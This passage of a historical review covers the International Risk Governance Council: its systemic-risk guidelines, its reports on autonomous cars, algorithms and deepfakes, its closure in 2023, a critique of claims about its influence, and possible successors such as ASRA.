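For a coal-exporting region, the steps would mean examining its customers' energy policies as well as the safety of its mines, and planning for a possible collapse in demand. IRGC later gave Australia as an example of a country that had prepared slowly and then had to rush. Under the guidelines, an organization may try to stop its system from tipping into a worse state or help it move to a better one. The guidelines treat some transformations as unavoidable, so defending the present arrangement is not always an option.

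No single organization controls a systemic risk. A bank can follow all seven steps and protect itself well, yet leave the financial system as fragile as before. Working out strategies with others is meant to help, but the guidelines cannot make competitors or foreign governments take part. IRGC was aware of the gap between theory and practice, and in November 2018 it held another workshop in Potsdam on how to make models of systemic risk useful to practitioners. The agenda included institutional barriers and scarce resources.

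### Autonomous cars, algorithms and deepfakes

IRGC's approach to new technologies at EPFL relied on adaptive regulation, in which officials set provisional rules and plan from the start to revise them as they collect evidence. A conference in London in January 2016 applied this approach to autonomous cars. According to the resulting report, waiting for perfect cars would prolong the deaths that human drivers cause, so the best time to introduce them might be when they are only somewhat safer than people. The report also presented an earlier start as possibly defensible if experience on the road made the cars improve faster. The argument depends on that improvement happening, and some road users would bear a risk now for the benefit of others later.

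Only a small part of IRGC's work was directly on artificial intelligence. The retrospective lists 44 publications from the EPFL years, of which three are the main ones on AI. The Swiss Re Institute supported the first two, and insurers have a clear interest in who is liable when software causes harm.

In July 2018, thirty scientists, developers, regulators and insurers met in Zurich to discuss algorithms that learn from data and make decisions. Their report recommended judging each use separately, because a medical diagnosis and a criminal sentence raise different problems. It also recommended that developers measure an algorithm's accuracy against human decisions and build standards into its design, and that those in charge establish when people must stay in control and when they can no longer take control back. Participants considered biased outcomes a key challenge and listed algorithms'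 ability to learn and change as new. The report is dated in that respect, since it describes the technology of 2018, mostly systems built for one task.

A second Zurich workshop in September 2019 led to *Forged Authenticity*, a policy brief on deepfakes. Deepfakes are synthetic images, video, audio or text that look or sound authentic. The brief sorts their harms into reputational damage, financial loss and manipulated decisions, each of which can affect individuals, organizations or society. Fake evidence in a court case, for example, can manipulate a decision at the level of an organization.

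IRGC proposed fifteen possible responses, including better tools for detecting fakes and verifying where content came from, guidance on how existing laws apply, and bans where someone can demonstrate harm. It also urged organizations to include deepfakes in their own risk assessments, partly to find out how often fraudsters were already using them. The brief, which reflects the technology of 2019, described fakes as becoming cheaper and harder to spot by the month.

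The November 2020 conference, "Governance of and by digital technology", was broader and less definite. Nearly 150 people attended, and speakers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Joanna Bryson and the legal scholar Karen Yeung. They discussed which rules might prevent harm, and the danger that unsupervised algorithms could leave people and institutions less able to make their own decisions. IRGC had been more specific in a working paper that May for the same European research project, arguing that regulators should move from general principles to particular uses, and that the European Union would have most influence where ethical values matter most, as in policing. IRGC admitted that year that it was "far from clear" what governments could or should do about artificial intelligence.

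### The last project

By 2020 people had been asking IRGC for some years what it did for sustainability. IRGC answered partly that risk governance is a neutral process, which any organization can use to reach its own goals. But it also said that it could choose to call a strategy good only if the strategy put sustainability ahead of competitiveness, economic growth or individual welfare. These answers are hard to reconcile, and a finance ministry that ranked those goals differently would have less reason to see IRGC as a neutral host.

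The final project, from 2022 to 2023, addressed the environmental part of the question. It started from the premise that a technology that solves one problem often creates another. IRGC's examples were plastic packaging, which keeps food fresh but can end up as particles in the sea, and digital services, which create economic opportunities but use more and more electricity. IRGC wanted to help researchers notice such trade-offs early by setting out the conditions a project must meet for its results to be sustainable.

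The work followed a sequence familiar from earlier IRGC projects. A workshop report in 2022 set out the concerns, the issues that cut across sectors and the possible responses. An edited volume in 2023 applied the findings to various emerging technologies. A third report, also in 2023, offered guidance to the groups involved.

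## The closure and what the council achieved

The sustainability project was still running when Florin announced that EPFL's center would close. In the April 2023 foreword to IRGC's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), Florin gave July as the closing date. Florin also wrote that staff were working to move IRGC's activities back to the foundation, and that readers would probably hear from it there next.

The foreword was unusually doubtful for an annual report. Florin asked whether IRGC should continue its work, or whether it had already done as much as it could and "the job" was done. Florin wrote that IRGC was too small to be relevant everywhere and that perhaps it should now adopt a definite goal such as sustainability. An organization sure of its next budget would be less likely to raise these questions in public, though they are reasonable after almost twenty years.

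EPFL says the center ceased its activities on 31 July 2023. IRGC had planned to carry on from the foundation, but Morgan and colleagues say it decided to close after exploring mergers with several other Swiss bodies, which they don't name. IRGC dates the decision to close the foundation to 2023, so the board dropped the April plan within about eight months.

The foundation's legal end is harder to date, but the most likely year is 2024. IRGC still says on its history page that the foundation "will close" in 2024, and says on its home page that it has closed, without giving a date. The board's decision in 2023 can't have been the legal end, because under Swiss law the supervising authority dissolves a foundation.

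The board considered several risk organizations as successors and chose the Laboratory for Energy Systems Analysis at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI). IRGC knew the institute well through Kröger and the 2013 meeting on small nuclear reactors. In early October 2024 the laboratory held a final "Reflection Workshop" near Zurich for former IRGC participants, PSI staff and others. The eight people who wrote the retrospective all took part, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it a year later.

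### Retirement or money

On its website, IRGC attributes the center's closure to the retirement of its managing director. Morgan and colleagues, who include that director, attribute it instead to difficulty finding additional funding, which they say arose because IRGC was an academic institution that acted as a think tank and wrote for a broad international audience.

They don't explain why, but the reasons are fairly easy to guess. Bodies that fund research usually want new findings, but IRGC mostly synthesized other people's. Governments and companies that pay think tanks often want advice on their own problems, but IRGC wrote generic guidelines.

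The two explanations are largely compatible. Florin's retirement explains why the center closed when it did. The center had a team of three at the end of 2022, so losing the director meant losing a third of the staff and most of the institutional memory. Lack of money better explains why the foundation couldn't take the work back. EPFL provided the core funding in 2022, and the only other funders IRGC thanked that year were the European Commission and the Swiss Re Institute. The Commission's money came through two research projects, one of which ended in May 2022 and the other in 2023.

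Neither explanation accounts for EPFL's part in the closure. Universities replace retiring directors when they want a center to continue, and EPFL evidently did not want this one enough to do so. ETH Zurich has also closed its risk center, which suggests that interest in risk as a general subject had weakened at both federal institutes. Morgan and colleagues report both closures but do not give the universities' reasons.

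IRGC's *Foundation Board* page lists four members for 2023: Granger Morgan, Ortwin Renn, the executive Martha Crawford and a representative of EPFL. Two of the four people responsible for closing the foundation therefore co-wrote the fullest account of why it closed.

### How far the influence can be traced

The same difficulty affects the retrospective's claims about what IRGC achieved. Seven of its eight authors appear in IRGC's 2022 report as its director or as members of its boards, and Renn led the work on the framework that the article praises most. The article acknowledges that many of its authors spent years keeping the organization alive. Besides misdating the first Beijing conference and the report on deficits, it dates the framework to 2003 in one passage and to 2005 in another. None of this makes its claims false, and few other people know the history as well as its authors do.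 But it offers little evidence that a reader could check, and it concedes that it was difficult to get beyond anecdotes and measure IRGC's impact.

The claims about research are the most plausible. According to Morgan and colleagues, many professional guidelines cite the framework, and citations of IRGC's generic work stayed high. In China, researchers have applied the framework to pollution, public health, food safety, natural disasters and campus bullying. That range suggests the framework was about as adaptable as Renn's team had hoped. But Morgan and colleagues give no citation counts and do not name the guidelines, and a citation could be a passing mention or a study built on the framework.

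Download figures give a rough idea of who was reading. In 2017 IRGC counted 2,429 downloads through its registration system, 268 through its newsletter and, from July, 3,558 from EPFL's open repository. Its breakdown of readers by sector was as follows:

| Sector | Share of downloads, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Research | 42% |
| Private | 28% |
| Public | 26% |
| International organizations | 2% |
| Civil society and NGOs | 2% |

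More than a quarter of downloads went to the public sector, a respectable share for fairly abstract reports. The figure for international organizations does little to support the claim by Morgan and colleagues that IRGC influenced policy primarily through bodies such as the OECD and the EU. However, a few well-placed readers can matter more than thousands of others, and some EU officials may have registered as public sector.

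Some accounts go further than the retrospective and name public bodies that use IRGC's frameworks, including the European Food Safety Authority and the Health Council of the Netherlands. Their evidence for the food authority is a 2009 book, *Food Safety Governance*, which Renn, the framework's main author, co-edited. The book therefore can't count as a statement by the agency itself. Their evidence for the Dutch council is the council's own report on nanotechnologies. But the council published that report in April 2006, seven months after the framework came out, so it could only be evidence of early interest, not of lasting use.

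IRGC's commissions are easier to verify than its influence, and some were good ones. The European Parliament commissioned the study behind the transatlantic comparison of regulation. In 2020, after IRGC and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs ran a workshop on solar radiation management, the Swiss environment office invited IRGC to report on the international governance of climate engineering. Ten years earlier, the Foundation Board had declined to put its name to Morgan and Ricke's paper on the subject. This is probably the clearest case of IRGC taking up a neglected issue early and being useful once officials became interested, though it doesn't show that any government changed its policy as a result.

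Liu Yanhua is the best example of IRGC's influence through an individual. As a Chinese vice-minister and IRGC board member, Liu supported academic work on risk analysis. According to Morgan and colleagues, Liu later chaired China's Climate Change Expert Committee and used IRGC's approach to examine the country's climate risks. One of those colleagues, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, was well placed to know. But Morgan and colleagues don't say what the committee did differently, or whether its work affected Chinese climate policy. The case also suggests that IRGC had the most effect on officials who had already joined it, which is a slow way to reach governments.

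An unnamed former OECD director called IRGC "the scout before the caravan". The authors take this to mean that IRGC guided the people who write and carry out policy, without supplying everything they needed. In their view, IRGC worked best when policy advisers made its ideas their own. If so, much of its success would be invisible, since advisers who adapt an idea may no longer mention its source. It would also be very hard to distinguish IRGC's influence from that of ideas that were already common.

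Resilience, a system's capacity to keep working and recover after a shock, is one example. Morgan and colleagues write that governments drew on the concept during the Covid-19 pandemic and that IRGC's earlier work provided theoretical foundations and practical guidance. IRGC's first guide to resilience, published in 2016, was its most downloaded report in 2017, with 1,112 downloads. But governments could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Morgan and colleagues also cite an American national academy report from 2012 and a presidential directive from 2013, both of which came out before the guide.

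Sometimes IRGC was the one influenced. Its work on synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts and systems, called for the kind of adaptive regulation that it later proposed for autonomous cars. Members of its advisory group were then helping the European Medicines Agency develop a similar approach to licensing drugs, and IRGC borrowed from that work. Applying the idea outside medicines was useful, but IRGC didn't invent it.

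Outside assessments are scarce. A post on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019), includes IRGC's framework in a review of approaches that scholars broadly consider "good practices" or that dominate in some parts of the world. This supports the view that specialists regarded the framework well. The post doesn't test whether agencies that used the framework made better decisions than those that didn't, and the retrospective doesn't cite such a test either. The State Secretariat's review before the move to Lausanne was closer to a formal evaluation, but it led to a new host rather than a published assessment of results.

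### What the authors concede

Morgan and colleagues admit in an endnote to their retrospective that IRGC had difficulty getting involved in advice on risks that cross borders and sectors, where several institutions have to cooperate, even though it was founded to deal with those risks. An agency with a clear mandate can commission a study and act on it. When responsibility is split among many agencies in several countries, often none of them has the authority or the budget to ask for help, so IRGC often had no obvious client.

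In the same note they say that IRGC had trouble getting invitations to advise at the national level, where many rules are made. The Swiss request for advice on climate engineering was an exception, though even that came from the environment office's international division. A small secretariat in Geneva or Lausanne would have struggled to follow the details of lawmaking in Washington, Beijing or Berlin, and generic guidelines leave most of the work to national officials.

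The paper also acknowledges that some people saw IRGC as slowing innovation, particularly in its work on the global governance of AI, where some technical experts thought existing regulation was already holding the field back. It presents this as a drawback of raising risks early. That may be right, but an organization that warns about neglected risks will also sometimes be wrong, and the paper doesn't discuss any warnings that proved unnecessary.

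### What is left, and who might replace it

IRGC's publications remain free to read on the foundation's website, and EPFL has archived the center's pages. According to Morgan and colleagues, the PSI laboratory is using the leftover money to keep the publications available, organize IRGC's legacy for further use and study the risks of the energy transition. They also say the laboratory will periodically ask members of the old network for advice. PSI says its Energy Economics Group is continuing IRGC's activities by analyzing those risks, and that details of the project will appear during 2026. The new program is much narrower than IRGC's, which in its last full year also covered digital currencies, nanotechnology, space debris and carbon removal.

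Morgan and colleagues argue that no other organization has taken over three of IRGC's roles: providing a neutral international forum for discussing technological risks, maintaining a network of experts that includes North America, Europe and China, and looking for risks that others neglect. They see the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), an independent initiative hosted by the United Nations Foundation, as the most serious candidate. They say that ASRA's framework builds on IRGC's work, but that it is too early to know how much of IRGC's networking ASRA might replace.

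ASRA has grown quickly. At its official launch it had a network of more than 50 practitioners and thinkers, according to Murphy's *ASRA celebrates one year anniversary and official launch*. Before the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, ASRA's *World needs a radical new approach to respond to global risks* called for a Global Systemic Risk Officer at the UN. In 2025 more than 250 experts attended its symposium, where ASRA released a preview of STEER, a tool for assessing systemic risks and choosing responses. STEER drew on pilots from the year before, as Hendel-Blackford explains in *Changing the principles that guide how we assess and respond*. ASRA wants governments to use it to improve their national risk registers, the lists of dangers they plan for.

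ASRA already does some of what IRGC did, and may well do more on systemic risk in general. By aiming at national risk registers, it is also trying to enter national work, which IRGC found hard to do. But ASRA openly advocates "transformative action" for the benefit of people, other species and ecosystems, whereas IRGC tried to be neutral. A company or government that dislikes ASRA's agenda has less reason to attend.

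ASRA also concentrates on how crises interact, while IRGC often brought together the people responsible for a single technology. In May 2022, for example, IRGC co-organized a two-day workshop at EPFL on collisions in low Earth orbit. SpaceX, Amazon and OneWeb, which were building or planning large satellite constellations, sent representatives, and former heads of NASA and the European Space Agency spoke. Participants generally agreed that compliance with existing guidelines was low, but not on which remedies would work fastest. For this kind of meeting, the paper's claim that nobody has replaced IRGC seems right, at least with respect to ASRA.

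They leave open the possibility that a new generation of risk experts will reactivate IRGC. The foundation has closed and its remaining money is committed to PSI, so anyone who tried would have the publications and some of the old contacts but would need a new legal body and a new funder.
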